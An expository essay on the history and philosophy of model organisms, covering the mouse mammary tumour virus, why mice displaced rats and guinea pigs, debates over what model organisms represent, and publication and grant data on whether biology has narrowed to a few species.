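In 1933 the staff of the Jackson Laboratory published *The existence of non-chromosomal influence in the incidence of mammary tumors*. They had crossed DBA, a strain with many breast tumours, with C57BL, which had very few, using DBA mothers in some crosses and C57BL mothers in others. Daughters from both crosses had one set of chromosomes from each strain, so if chromosomes alone determined cancer risk, the two groups should have had the same tumour rate. Instead, the daughters of DBA mothers had more tumours. In 1935 Little and William Murray estimated that the non-chromosomal influence was about six times as strong as any chromosomal influence.

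Besides chromosomes, a mother could pass something to her young through the egg, the womb or her milk. In *Some possible effects of nursing on mammary gland tumor incidence in mice*, Bittner (1936) tested the milk by giving newborn mice from a high-tumour strain to foster mothers from a low-tumour strain. The fostered mice had far fewer tumours. Bittner later reported tumour rates of 1.4 per cent over twenty generations descended from fostered strain A mice and 1.9 per cent over ten generations descended from fostered C3H mice. *Some Data on the Distribution of the Milk Factor* compares these figures with less consistent results from other laboratories. Young mice from a low-tumour strain could also develop tumours after nursing from a high-tumour foster mother.

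Bittner first raised the possibility of a virus in 1939. Ten years later, according to Bevilacqua's *The Viral Origin of Human Breast Cancer* (2022), another group isolated virus particles from milk and photographed them with an electron microscope. Biologists now call the virus mouse mammary tumour virus. Bevilacqua also argues that a closely related virus causes most human breast cancer, but this claim remains disputed.

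Genes still affected tumour development. In an experiment described in *Role of Genes and their Relationship to Extrachromosomal Factors* (1948), Heston and colleagues mated C3H females with C57 black males, then mated the daughters with males of one strain or the other. All the granddaughters had the same kind of mother and had drunk comparable milk, but those with C3H fathers developed significantly more tumours. They were also better at passing the agent to young mice they nursed.

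Heston also started a line of C3H mice by taking six pups from the womb and giving them to a C57 black foster mother. Of the 194 females in this line that had reached at least 14 months, 47 had developed breast tumours, and 69 were still alive and might yet develop them. Extracts from three of the tumours had not yet caused tumours in other mice, whereas extracts from ordinary C3H tumours did so within ten months. Heston could not completely exclude a hidden agent but thought that genes and hormones could probably cause the disease without one.

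The division between infected and uninfected strains was less clear than it first seemed. Pullinger (1953), in *Evidence of Milk Factor in a Strain of CBA Mice*, found the virus in CBA, a strain with relatively few tumours. Around 1970 Peter Bentvelzen and colleagues showed that mice of the GR strain inherit the virus in their chromosomes and pass it on like a gene. *On the concept and elucidation of endogenous retroviruses* describes the explanation of mouse breast cancer as moving from heredity to infection and then, for some strains, back to heredity. The virus causes tumours by inserting its DNA next to genes that control cell growth, and researchers used these insertions to find several such genes.

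This history suggests that a standard organism can do more than confirm what its makers already believe. The standard fly gave Mendelian results partly because Bridges had built it to. Little's group also bred its mice around a theory of heredity, but fixing the genes let the group detect a cause that was not genetic, and Little put his name to the finding. In a mixed stock, anyone could have blamed the difference between the two kinds of daughters on genes the breeders had failed to notice, but this was much harder to argue with DBA and C57BL.

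Inbreeding had also helped to hide the virus. A C3H mother gave her daughters both her genes and her milk, so the disease appeared in each generation, as a hereditary trait would. Breeders who kept each strain to itself could not separate the effects of genes and milk. Researchers willing to test the hereditary theory made the discovery by crossing strains in both directions and then exchanging their young. Standard mice made that test possible, but researchers who bought C3H mice only to study their tumours could have gone on believing that the cause was purely genetic.

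### Why the mouse overtook the rat and the guinea pig

Laboratories adopted guinea pigs and rats before mice. Researchers had used guinea pigs to study epilepsy by 1899, and the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardized the rat from 1906, three years before Little's first sibling matings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wistar's uniform rats with making results easier to reproduce. Wistar also supplied rats to other laboratories, so neither standardization nor a central supplier was unique to the mouse. Sewall Wright, another student of Castle's, analysed inbred families of guinea pigs at the US Department of Agriculture, so inbreeding was not unique to the mouse either.

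Slow breeding explains much of the guinea pig's decline. Its pregnancy lasts more than two months and usually produces only a few young, so breeding twenty generations takes far longer than it does with mice. The rat breeds almost as fast as the mouse but weighs about ten times as much, so it costs more to keep in large numbers. It remained a favourite in physiology and psychology, where its size made surgery easier and its tameness was useful. Mice were better for genetics because fanciers had already bred them with a wide range of visible mutations, and cancer research funding then paid for many inbred strains with different diseases.

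Large colonies also kept producing new mutants, much as Morgan's fly cultures had. One spontaneous mutation made mice overeat and become very fat, and biologists eventually traced it to the gene for leptin, a hormone that signals when an animal has eaten enough. But waiting for mutations was slow, and searching for them systematically took too much space. For most of the twentieth century, mouse genetics remained a much smaller field than fly genetics.

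From the late 1980s, gene targeting let researchers choose which gene to alter. They used embryonic stem cells, which come from a very early embryo and can develop into any tissue of the body. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard describe the steps. Researchers add DNA containing a damaged version of the gene to stem cells in a dish. In rare cells the damaged version replaces the normal one, and researchers use a chemical selection to pick those cells out. They then inject them into another early embryo, which grows into a mouse made of both kinds of cell. If some of its eggs or sperm come from the altered cells, it can pass the damaged gene to its young. Mating the young that inherit the gene with one another produces "knockout" mice, which have no working copy.

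Geneticists could now take a gene discovered in flies or worms and find out how losing it affected a mammal. If the missing gene killed the embryo, they could use an enzyme borrowed from a bacteriophage to delete it only in a chosen tissue, such as the liver. For many years comparable stem cells from rats largely failed, so researchers who wanted to remove a chosen gene from a mammal had to use mice. Thousands of knockout strains followed, although patents later restricted the sharing of some engineered mice. The rat's disadvantage shrank once researchers could edit genes directly in a fertilized egg with CRISPR-based tools.

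### What the four histories can and cannot show

Histories of particular organisms are good at showing how people made choices. Rader's history shows that the Jackson Laboratory developed its high- and low-tumour strains both for its own research and to help close a budget deficit, a motive that someone reading only the published papers might miss. Chance and unrelated aims also shaped the choice of the fly and of K-12, so biologists did not simply compare the available species and pick the best one.

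The four histories are much weaker evidence about why some organisms succeed, because historians chose these organisms after they had become famous. All four breed quickly, and all had people who shared or sold their stocks, but species that never caught on may have had the same advantages. The rat and guinea pig show that a standardized or inbred animal can still lose ground. A proper test would need histories of many more failures, such as Huxley's *Gammarus*.

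A historian cannot observe what biologists would have found with another animal. Russell believed that without Little, inbred mice would have developed much more slowly and had far fewer uses, but admitted to being biased. The claim about slower development is doubtful, because Leonell Strong, Halsey Bagg and E. C. MacDowell all bred important mouse strains, so several would probably have existed anyway. Mass production in the 1930s seems to have depended more on Little, who raised the money and lobbied Congress, but another supplier might have emerged to meet the same demand.

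Ankeny and Leonelli (2019) found in *Organisms in experimental research* that historians had relied almost entirely on qualitative methods, concentrated on genetics and molecular biology, and largely neglected research outside Britain and the United States. Model organisms are a tiny fraction of the species that biologists have used, so even accurate accounts of the fly, *E. coli*, the worm and the mouse cannot show how often the choice of organism closed off a question in biology as a whole.

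## What philosophers say a model organism represents

Biologists identified the cell-death genes in one laboratory strain of one worm species, then drew conclusions about animals in general. Philosophers of science disagree about what justifies generalizing this way. Some think a worm represents other animals much as a map represents a city, while others compare it to a sample or an instrument. Each view gives a different reason why studying an organism may fail to answer a question.

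### Scope and target

In the seventeenth century the anatomist Marcello Malpighi studied the lungs of frogs, which are simpler than a mammal's but have a similar basic structure. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) uses research on frogs to separate two ideas. The representational target is the phenomenon researchers use an organism to study, here respiration. The representational scope is the range of organisms to which they extend the results, here mammals.

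A study's target (what it tries to explain) and its scope (the range of organisms its results apply to) can both be narrow. The biologist Scott Gilbert studied red-eared terrapins to learn how turtles turn soft tissue into the bone of the shell, and the results needed to hold only for turtles. For a model organism such as the worm *C. elegans*, the target is the whole animal and the scope extends far beyond its own species. In their 2020 book, Ankeny and Leonelli argue that this combination sets model organisms apart.

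Most laboratories study only a small part of their animal, so this breadth is a goal of the community and seldom of a single project. Ankeny and Leonelli concede that for some researchers the goal may be little more than rhetoric for grant applications. Researchers also often claim a wide scope before they have evidence for it. Early supporters of model organisms assumed that small genomes contained compact versions of the genes in larger ones. Sequencing later showed that many worm and fly genes differ greatly from their mammalian counterparts, and the amount of DNA in a species turned out to be a poor guide to its complexity.

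Ankeny and Leonelli use a theory by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen to explain how a worm can represent a human. In this theory, a map stands for a particular city and highlights certain features, such as distances on the paper. Its scale is a key for converting those distances into real ones, which the reader attributes to the city. The map can represent the city even if it is wrong. In Ankeny and Leonelli's version, the worm stands for other animals, and the key includes the assumption that evolution has conserved important processes.

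The key also includes what Ankeny and Leonelli call placelessness, the assumption that organisms can be understood apart from their surroundings. Constant laboratory conditions make it harder to study how climate, soil or other species affect an organism. On this account, a question becomes closed to research when it concerns what researchers have agreed to hold constant.

Alcohol research shows how this can happen. Mice and rats seldom drink much alcohol if they can have water instead. In 1979 Theodore Cicero set out conditions for an acceptable animal model of alcoholism. The animal had to drink voluntarily, consume enough to affect its body, and want the alcohol for its effects rather than its taste or calories. It also had to work for the alcohol and develop tolerance and dependence. Conditions like these helped make rodents acceptable stand-ins for people, but some researchers then concentrated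 on genetics and physiology and left social causes to colleagues who studied humans.

### Why thale cress succeeded and *Xenopus* faltered

Ankeny and Leonelli use "repertoire" for a combination of ideas, materials, organization and institutions that gives researchers a lasting blueprint for doing and financing a kind of research. Some components belong to the organism, such as fast breeding, small size, a small genome and standard strains. Others belong to the community of researchers who study it: a shared belief in evolutionary conservation, free exchange of data and materials, databases, stock centres, persuasive leaders and long-term government funding. The rest concern the wider society, including political interest in molecular biology, property rules that allow exchange, and universities willing to hire people and build facilities.

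Thale cress acquired these components slowly. The German botanist Friedrich Laibach began collecting wild varieties in the late 1930s because he was attracted by their diversity, short generations and simple genetics. In the mid-1960s the editor of a new newsletter called the plant a "botanical *Drosophila*". But most funding for plant research went to crops, and chemicals that readily caused mutations in other organisms worked poorly on thale cress, so obtaining a few mutants could take months.

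In 1986 biologists found an easy way to make mutants, using a bacterium that inserts DNA into plant cells. By then the US National Science Foundation had decided to fund research on thale cress generously, partly because James Watson lobbied for it. Within five years Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union were also funding research on the plant. An international project finished sequencing its genome in 2000. By that time researchers had a steering committee and stock centres in Britain and the United States.

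Laibach's plant had most of its biological advantages for about forty years before it became popular, so those advantages were not enough to make it popular. This history is better evidence than a comparison between two species, because the plant stayed much the same while other components changed. However, the new technique and the new money came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

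Embryologists had long experience with the frog *Xenopus laevis*, but Ankeny and Leonelli put its generation time at nearly three years, which they say practically rules out the genetic analysis expected of a model organism. Its genome is also duplicated, so one working copy of a gene may hide the loss of the other. Genetic research became easier when researchers took up a related frog with the usual two sets of chromosomes, sequenced both species' genomes and gained tools for editing genes directly.

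Yet NIH included *Xenopus* in its first official list even though it lacked a complete repertoire. The mouse is harder to reconcile with the theory. Ankeny and Leonelli acknowledge that it may be the most prominent model organism but lacks much of the repertoire. Suppliers sell many strains, companies restrict access to data, and mouse researchers have no unified community. A species therefore doesn't need every component to succeed. The full set of components fits thale cress and the worm well, but Ankeny and Leonelli developed it largely by studying the research communities around those two organisms.

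A repertoire can discourage researchers from switching species. Those who already have strains, methods and colleagues for one species may keep using it even where another would suit the problem better, a tendency Ankeny and Leonelli call "organism imperialism". Giving another species the same advantages would take sustained funding, and Ankeny and Leonelli doubt that funding will return to the scale of the 1990s.

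### When shared resources lose their funding

Ankeny and Leonelli argue that the components of a repertoire depend on one another. Without careful management and continued fundraising, they write, the shared resources would have disappeared and the organisms would have lost much of their appeal. The closure of fly stock centres in the 1990s gives this claim some support. Fly researchers lobbied for help, NIH and the National Science Foundation jointly funded the centre most closely connected with FlyBase, the fly's main database, and users began to pay charges. Ankeny and Leonelli call the episode a temporary setback, which suggests that a species can remain a model organism after losing some infrastructure if its community is strong enough to repair the rest.

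Something similar happened with thale cress in the 2010s, when its main database lost its National Science Foundation grant and began charging for subscriptions. The plant remained a standard laboratory organism.

FlyBase lost its funding more abruptly in May 2025, when the US government terminated the NIH grant that supported it, along with most of Harvard University's other federal research grants. Its staff asked fly laboratories for contributions. A federal judge ruled that September that the government had acted unlawfully. The cut came from a dispute with Harvard and had nothing to do with the usefulness of flies. If fly research later declined, fading interest would therefore be easier than usual to rule out as the original cause, although Harvard's own fly laboratories also lost grants in the dispute.

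It is too early to use publications as a test, because many papers from 2025 and 2026 report work that began before the cut. If Ankeny and Leonelli are right, newcomers should suffer first, because established fly laboratories have their own stocks and know whom to ask. A cancer researcher who wants to test one gene in flies relies on the database to learn which mutants exist and what others have found out about them.

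### Krogh's principle and the squid

The Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that many problems are most convenient to study in a particular animal. Krogh and the physiologist Christian Bohr studied breathing in tortoises because a tortoise's windpipe divides high in the neck, so they could examine each lung separately. Biologists now call this idea Krogh's principle, and philosophers call a species chosen this way a Krogh organism.

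The squid *Loligo*, a well-known example, has a nerve fibre up to about a millimetre wide, large enough for researchers to thread a wire inside. With a method called the voltage clamp, they could hold the voltage across the fibre's surface steady and measure the current flowing through it. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used such measurements to explain the nerve impulse by the movement of sodium and potassium ions.

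According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sara Green and colleagues argue that researchers choose Krogh organisms because some unusual feature makes a trait easier to study, not because the species resembles others. Such organisms seldom have standard strains or lasting infrastructure, and they usually do not support generalizations as model organisms do. The squid is an exception to the last point. Its nerve impulses work much as ours do, so research on a narrow problem produced findings that apply very widely. The two kinds of organism therefore differ more in the range of problems studied and the resources available for the species than in how far a finding extends.

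Sometimes the unusual feature is resistance to a disease. Naked mole rats rarely develop cancer, so researchers study them to learn why. Such a species can suggest a treatment, but its protection may depend on a mechanism that humans lack. The encyclopedia also cites Hardalupas (2021), who argues that artificial neural networks are closer to Krogh organisms than to model organisms, because they have no shared ancestry with animals to indicate which ones they represent.

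Under Krogh's principle, a question can't be answered until somebody finds a suitable animal and has the means to work on it. Beadle followed the same reasoning when he switched from the fly to *Neurospora*. But following the principle everywhere would leave other questions unanswered. If physiologists study nerves only in squid and lungs only in tortoises, nobody learns how nerves and lungs work together in one animal.

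### Samples and instruments

The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie deny that a model organism represents other organisms in the way a theoretical model represents its subject. They compare it to a specimen, a typical member of a larger class. Geneticists who studied crossing over in flies could extend their findings to moths, cats and several plants because they had reason to think all these organisms shared the process.

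Sartori's *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* (2023) identifies three arguments in Levy and Currie's 2015 paper for distinguishing model organisms from theoretical models. First, scientists construct theoretical models but take organisms from the wild. Second, they know far more about the contents of a model they built than about a living animal. Third, they compare a model with its target feature by feature, whereas an inference from one species to another usually rests on indirect evidence, especially common ancestry.

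Sartori replies that these are differences of degree. Laboratory organisms are partly artificial, and coming from the wild does not make a fly a reliable guide to humans. Scientists do not fully understand all the models they build, either. Physicists, for example, took about two hundred years to notice that Newton's mechanics allows random behaviour. Every comparison between a model and the world also relies on background assumptions. Someone who uses a simple equation for predators and prey must have reasons to think that real populations behave roughly that way.

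These replies show that an organism can be both a specimen and a representation, but Levy and Currie still have a point about evidence. Common ancestry gives biologists a reason to expect two species to be alike before they have checked the particular trait. People who build a model from scratch need some other reason to expect it to resemble its target. Ankeny and Leonelli accept that ancestry is essential to research on model organisms, though they think it explains too little about how biologists use these organisms.

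If a model organism is a specimen of a wider group, biologists cannot use it to answer questions about traits in which it is untypical of that group. The N2 worm is a fair specimen for many purposes but a poor one for feeding behaviour, because its *npr-1* mutation arose in the laboratory. To study that behaviour, biologists need a wider sample of worms, since better databases or more money for N2 would not make it more typical.

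Marcel Weber, another philosopher, regards model organisms mainly as instruments for finding causes. Standard strains and genetic tools let researchers change one thing and see what follows. Weber also stresses that work on an organism produces techniques for later use. An example is chromosome walking, which fly geneticists developed to isolate genes known only by their positions. They started with a known piece of DNA near the gene, found a fragment that overlapped it, then another that overlapped that one, and so on until they reached the gene.

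Weber objects to calling organisms theoretical models because such a model needs a definite rule for what each part stands for. In a mechanical model, the symbol *F* stands for force. A fly has no single such rule, since biologists use it for many purposes and only some involve representing anything. Sartori answers that scientists also reinterpret theoretical models between uses, as when they apply equations for fluid flow to electromagnetism. An organism can also be both a tool and a representation.

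Ankeny and Leonelli go further and argue that biologists cannot adopt the tools without the assumptions behind them. For example, biologists used certain fly genes to search for similar genes in hundreds of other animals, and would not have looked if they had not expected evolution to conserve those genes. Their claim is plausible for gene searches but too strong as a general rule. Doctors once used *Xenopus* frogs as a pregnancy test because the frogs respond to a human hormone, without having to treat them as a model of human reproduction.

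On Weber's view, researchers cannot answer a question in a species when they cannot intervene in the right place, but a new technique can make the question answerable in the same species. Gene editing did this for *Xenopus*, and RNA interference for the flour beetle *Tribolium*. The view applies less well to phenomena that a species lacks, because researchers cannot find the cause of something that does not happen in that species, even with a very good instrument.

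### Exemplars, surrogates and carriers

In 2009 the biologist Jessica Bolker distinguished two uses of model organisms that require different evidence. An exemplar represents a larger group, as the zebrafish does when biologists use it to study how vertebrate embryos develop. A surrogate replaces a particular target, usually humans, and must respond to a treatment as the target would. A mouse can be a good surrogate for testing one drug even if it is an unusual mammal in other ways.

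The two uses can also lead researchers to neglect different questions. Those who treat one species as an exemplar of its group may overlook variation within the group, while those who need a surrogate may settle for matching symptoms and neglect causes. Psychiatric researchers, for instance, cannot give a mouse schizophrenia as people experience it, so they study measurable traits such as poor working memory. A drug that improves a mouse's memory may help patients, but the result does not explain why people develop the disorder.

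Ankeny and Leonelli object to dividing model organisms into exemplars and surrogates. They argue that model organisms often serve as both, and that the division draws attention away from the many species besides humans that they represent. They are right about the organisms, but the two uses still require different evidence. A zebrafish study may support a claim about vertebrate embryos and still be a weak basis for choosing a drug dose.

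The encyclopedia summarizes a compromise by Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), who argue that the organism carries models but is not one itself. Researchers select and interpret some of its parts or processes, then build a model from them. The same fly can thus carry one model of crossing over and another of embryonic development, and the failure of one need not discredit the other.

This view helps to distinguish phenomena that researchers have neglected from those that an organism lacks. If researchers have never selected the relevant part of an organism, they can build a new model from the animals they already keep, as worm biologists did when they began to study natural viruses. If the organism has no such part, they need another carrier. Sartori cautions that researchers cannot always treat the selected parts separately, because a mechanism may depend on the rest of the animal.

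### Spelling out the inference

Sartori agrees with Ankeny and Leonelli that organisms represent one another but thinks they make the key too broad. Their key includes institutions, funding and shared skills along with biological principles. These may give researchers reason to trust a conclusion, but they do not specify what the conclusion is. Sartori argues that to draw a specific conclusion, researchers need a local key, a rule for converting a particular result into a claim about another species. A simple one might adjust a drug dose for differences in body weight.

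More complicated keys match parts by their function. In vertebrates, the protein CTCF largely determines how the genome folds into separate regions. The fly has its own version, but it appears at only 28 per cent of the boundaries between regions, and other proteins are probably more important there. It would therefore be wrong to assume that each fly protein does the same job in humans. Matching the two groups of proteins by function is safer, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that humans also have proteins that fold the genome, though perhaps not the same ones.

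Scientists often leave the local key unstated. Sartori cites a 2021 study of how anaesthetics impair the behaviour of worms, which presents the results as relevant to people but gives little detail on how worm behaviour corresponds to human behaviour. Sartori's account therefore identifies a danger that the other accounts mostly overlook. Researchers can believe they have answered a question about humans when they have answered it only for worms, and the human question then goes unstudied because it looks settled.

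The emphasis on local keys also weakens Ankeny and Leonelli's claim that model organisms have greater representational power than other experimental organisms. In a study of how the genome folds, the fly has a narrow target, as Gilbert's terrapins did. The fly has a wide target only when someone combines many studies, each with its own key.

### What laboratory uniformity leaves out

In a review of Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020), Bolker (2022) complains that they acknowledge how artificial laboratory organisms are but do not say how this limits the organisms as models. Results that hold only for organisms that vary little and live in constant conditions may be a poor guide to humans, who vary a great deal and live in many environments.

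Bolker also objects to how Ankeny and Leonelli judge a good model. They ask whether it is plausible, meaning that other researchers accept it and that it fits the field's existing knowledge, questions and methods. Bolker replies that what researchers believe about an organism does not determine whether its biology matches that of another species. Ankeny and Leonelli do say that a plausible model may lack strong evidence, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Plausibility helps explain why researchers adopt a model, but a patient who may receive a drug needs to know whether the model is valid.

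Ankeny and Leonelli note that standard organisms are poorly suited to research on environmental influences, and they describe efforts to bring variation back. Worm researchers have built a collection of wild strains with their genome sequences, and other researchers study wild house mice that have become resistant to rat poison. Ankeny and Leonelli interpret this work as deliberately loosening the original repertoire. Once biologists understood an organism under constant conditions, they could begin to ask how much those conditions mattered.

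This answers part of Bolker's objection, because standardization need not close a question permanently and knowledge of a standard strain can make variation easier to study. But researchers still cannot tell from this how far any existing result extends. Many databases also contain little information about the conditions of the original experiments, so it may be impossible to determine afterwards whether food or housing affected a result.

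Reintroducing variation can also create new limits. Some researchers give laboratory animals richer surroundings so that they behave more naturally. According to the encyclopedia, Nemati (2026) argues that recording this behaviour still requires standard equipment and methods, and that these influence which behaviours the animals can show.

### Twenty reasons for choosing an organism

Biologists usually weigh many considerations when they choose a species. Michael Dietrich, Ankeny, Leonelli and others collected scientists' explanations of their choices and in 2020 published twenty criteria in five clusters, which the encyclopedia reproduces:

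| Cluster | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Access | Ease of supply; access to the phenomenon; ethical considerations |
| Tractability | Standardization; viability and durability; responsiveness; available methods and techniques; risks to researchers |
| Resourcing | Previous use; epistemic resources; training requirements; informational resources |
| Economies | Institutional support; financial considerations; community support; affective and cultural attributes |
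| Promise | Commercial and other applications; comparative potential; translational potential; novelty |

The criteria can conflict, and the list doesn't weight them. Research on monkeys may have more translational potential than research on flies, meaning it is more likely to help patients, but it costs more and raises greater ethical concerns. The importance of a criterion also depends on the research problem. Standardization matters a great deal for mapping genes but much less for studying why pigeons behave differently from one another.

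Several criteria for choosing an organism, including previous use, available methods, stored information and community support, become easier to meet as more researchers use it. When Brenner chose the worm in the 1960s, few of these resources existed, so he had to rely mainly on its biology. A student choosing it today also gets a sequenced genome, a stock centre and thousands of colleagues. Each choice can be sensible, yet together they can leave a better-suited species unstudied. Scientists also have a reason to choose an organism that few others use, since they may build a reputation by working on it.

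The list records the reasons scientists were willing to give, which may not be their actual reasons. For example, Tatum chose K-12 for convenience, but he could truthfully have cited its fast growth.

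## What publication and grant data show about narrowing and access

If a standard species becomes more attractive with each new user, biologists should concentrate on fewer species over time. Researchers who have counted papers and grants disagree about whether this has happened. American research on the brain and behaviour shifted towards a few animals between the 1990s and 2017, while biomedical research as a whole expanded to more species. Both can be true because a field can add many rarely studied species while most of its papers are about one. Other researchers found that when certain engineered mice became easier to obtain, because the company DuPont stopped restricting their academic use, new scientists began using them and studied new topics.

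### American research on the brain and behaviour

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from Farris's *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*. Farris read the abstracts of the US National Science Foundation's research awards for neuroscience and animal behaviour from every second year between 1997 and 2017. If an abstract did not name an animal, Farris looked up what the scientist was publishing at the time. Farris grouped awards for the mouse, zebrafish, fruit fly and worm together because biologists had good tools for changing these animals' genes. The second group contained awards for all other animals and for computer modelling.

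The four genetic species' share of awards rose from 17 per cent in 1997 to almost 28 per cent in 2017, but their number of awards fell from roughly 34 to 20 as the total fell from 200 to 70. Awards for everything else fell from about 166 to 50. The Foundation's spending on these fields stayed level after inflation until at least 2011, but it was making fewer and larger awards. Grants to scientists working alone fell from 160 in 1993 to 30 in 2017. Applications to the division that handled these grants rose between 2001 and 2011, so scientists had probably not lost interest.

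Part of this shift may have had little effect on the variety of animals studied. Farris's second group includes rats, chickens and *Xenopus* frogs, which laboratories had used for decades. A neuroscientist who switched from rats to mice, both common laboratory rodents, would add to the measured shift.

Farris's count of insect papers avoids this problem. Among neuroscience papers by US authors, 53 concerned *Drosophila* and 28 concerned other insects in 1997. In 2017, 106 concerned *Drosophila* and 16 concerned other insects, so *Drosophila*'s share of the insect papers rose from 65 to 87 per cent. These are small numbers from single years, but Farris found significant trends in the same directions from 1990 to 2017. Papers on zebrafish also increased while papers on other fish declined.

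### Broader counts

Erick Peirson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017). They used software that recognizes organism names in text to analyse the biomedical literature since 1975 (Peirson, *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science*, 2017). They found that the diversity of organisms had increased substantially, and argued that a handful of model organisms does not dominate the field. Diversity grew more slowly in the 1990s, possibly because funding changed. They also suspect that NIH-funded research is considerably less diverse than biomedical research in general.

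Searching papers for organism names is an imperfect way to identify the organisms researchers used. Farris checked the first 100 neuroscience papers that a broad search for the mouse returned in each of three years. Each year's 100 included 13 to 17 that should not have counted as mouse studies, but searching titles alone would have missed 36 to 39 that should have counted. The errors barely changed from 2005 to 2017, so they probably did not create the trends in Farris's data. They could still distort comparisons between species if authors name some animals in their titles more often than others.

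In *Publication trends in model organism research*, Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014) found that the number of papers in one journal, *Genetics*, on organisms other than the NIH-designated models had fallen sharply since 1960, but the overall diversity of species had not declined. Across 40 years of the wider literature, they also found that official recognition did not guarantee a growing number of papers on the designated organisms.

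The number of findings can also grow while the number of papers stays steady. According to *Model organism databases* (2016), biologists publish about 500 papers a year on fission yeast, a fairly stable number. But until the mid-1990s a typical paper might describe the isolation of one gene and a little about its function, while later papers contain far more information.

Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, searched for organism names in the titles and available abstracts of 18,698 papers, going back to the journal's first issue in 1916. Almost half the papers came from the last 20 years of that period, so raw counts would have risen for nearly every species, and they compared each organism's share of papers instead. The fly's share was stable for a century, but the mould *Neurospora* was prominent in the 1950s and then faded. Bacteria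 also rose and declined, although Telis and colleagues point out that biologists often use *E. coli* as a tool without mentioning it in the abstract.

Plant geneticists publishing in *Genetics* seem to have depended less on their most-studied species in the 2010s than in the 1910s, which counts against the idea that research was once more varied. In the early years, almost all the papers that mentioned a plant were about maize, whereas thale cress accounted for almost half of plant mentions in the latest decade. The early evidence is thinner, however, because the journal published few papers then and abstracts from before 1946 are seldom available.

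Jamie Davies found in 2007 that developmental biologists' choice of species roughly follows a power law. The number of papers declines smoothly from the most studied species to the least, with no break between model organisms and the rest. Suppose a field studies 100 species, and the second most popular has half as many papers as the first, the third a third as many, and so on. The top four species then have 40 per cent of the papers and the top thirteen have 61 per cent. Either figure could be the correct share for model organisms, depending on how many species one counts as models.

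### How a field can widen and narrow at once

Diversity can mean the number of species studied or how evenly researchers divide their attention among them. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, ten on each of ten species. Some years later it still publishes 100, but 80 are about one species and the other 20 are each about a different species. The number of species studied has more than doubled, to 21, but most of the research is now about one of them.

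Ecologists combine number and evenness in a measure called the inverse Simpson index, or effective number of species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of papers on species *i*, the effective number is

1 / Σ*p*ᵢ²

When every species has an equal share, the result is simply the number of species. When a few species have most of the papers, it is much lower:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Species studied | 10 | 21 |
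| Papers on the most studied species | 10 | 80 |
| Sum of squared shares | 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 | 0.8² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.642 |
| Effective number of species | 10 | 1.6 |

The sum of squared shares is the chance that two papers picked at random, with replacement, are about the same species. In this example it rises from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. Research therefore narrowed drastically as measured by the effective number of species, even though it broadened as measured by a simple count of species.

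Farris's insect papers became more concentrated by this measure between 1997 and 2017, whichever other insects they covered. The figures do not list those insects separately, but if each paper concerned one species, the effective number of species in 1997 was between 1.8 (if all 28 papers on other insects were about the same species) and 2.3 (if they were about 28 different ones). In 2017 it was at most 1.3.

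The result from *Genetics* has a similar explanation. If a journal publishes three papers on each of 20 unusual species in one period and one on each in the next, the number of papers on them falls by two thirds while the number of species stays the same. A single paper may keep a species in the count, but it can't support the stocks, methods and trained people that continuing research needs.

The number of species studied can also rise because more papers are published, even if researchers' preferences stay the same. If one paper in a thousand concerns a certain frog, a sample of 100 papers has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. Long-term comparisons should therefore use samples of equal size or a measure that depends less on rare species, such as the effective number of species.

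Finally, Farris studied one field in one country, while Peirson and colleagues covered biomedical research in general. If neuroscientists abandoned crickets and electric fish while microbiologists took up hundreds of new bacteria, the overall range of organisms studied could grow, but that would not help researchers studying how crickets recognize songs.

### Did funding cause the shift?

Farris found that American papers on the brain and behaviour moved towards genetic model organisms before grants did. This suggests that either researchers or journal editors and referees began the change, and that funding agencies reinforced it later. Scientists had a good reason to switch, because during the 1980s and 1990s geneticists learned to add, remove and control genes in these few species, and the resulting papers appeared in prestigious journals.

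The order in which papers and grants appeared is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records start at different times. Farris counted insect and fish papers from 1990 but sorted grants by organism only from 1995 for NIH and 1997 for the National Science Foundation. NIH neuroscience awards for the genetic species were already rising when the grant data began. NIH's genome centre was funding work on the worm and the mouse by 1991, so earlier grants may have helped produce the papers that seemed to come before the money.

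Comparisons with other countries suggest more than one cause. Outside the United States, papers on the genetic species also increased, and papers on the rat, chicken and *Xenopus* also decreased, so American agencies cannot be wholly responsible. But papers on other insects and other fish declined significantly only in the United States. Abroad, papers on other insects showed no sign of a trend, while the decline in papers on other fish was close to statistically significant, so fish research may have declined there as well.

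NIH recognized the rat, chicken and *Xenopus* as model organisms, yet all three lost ground in neuroscience. In those years they lacked genetic tools comparable to the mouse's. Their decline fits Dietrich and colleagues' finding that recognition alone did not guarantee more papers, and it suggests that genetic tools mattered more than NIH recognition.

### Who wins grants at NIH

By 2016 researchers who used some model organisms were complaining about funding too. A 2015 analysis by Michael Wangler, Keith Yamamoto and Hugo Bellen suggested that NIH support for *Drosophila* research was falling. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, responded at a genetics conference with figures on the R01, the agency's standard research grant. The main result was that, since 2008, applications to study flies, worms, zebrafish or *Xenopus* had succeeded more often than R01 applications in general (Genes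 to Genomes, *Collins reports model organism funding at TAGC16*, 2016).

This comparison can mislead because NIH consists of separate institutes with very different success rates. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds a disproportionate share of research on these organisms, approved 29.6 per cent of applications in 2015. The National Cancer Institute approved 13 per cent, and NIH as a whole approved 18 per cent. Suppose fly researchers sent four fifths of their applications to NIGMS and the rest to the cancer institute, and each institute approved them at its usual rate. Then 26 per cent would succeed, well above the NIH average, even though neither institute favoured flies.

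NIGMS largely removed this problem by examining its own R01 applications. Those that proposed to study widely used organisms still succeeded more often than the institute's average. Only 152 applications proposed to study any of the 17 rarely used organisms that NIGMS selected. These succeeded about as often as applications to study flies, *Xenopus* and zebrafish, and as the institute's applications overall.

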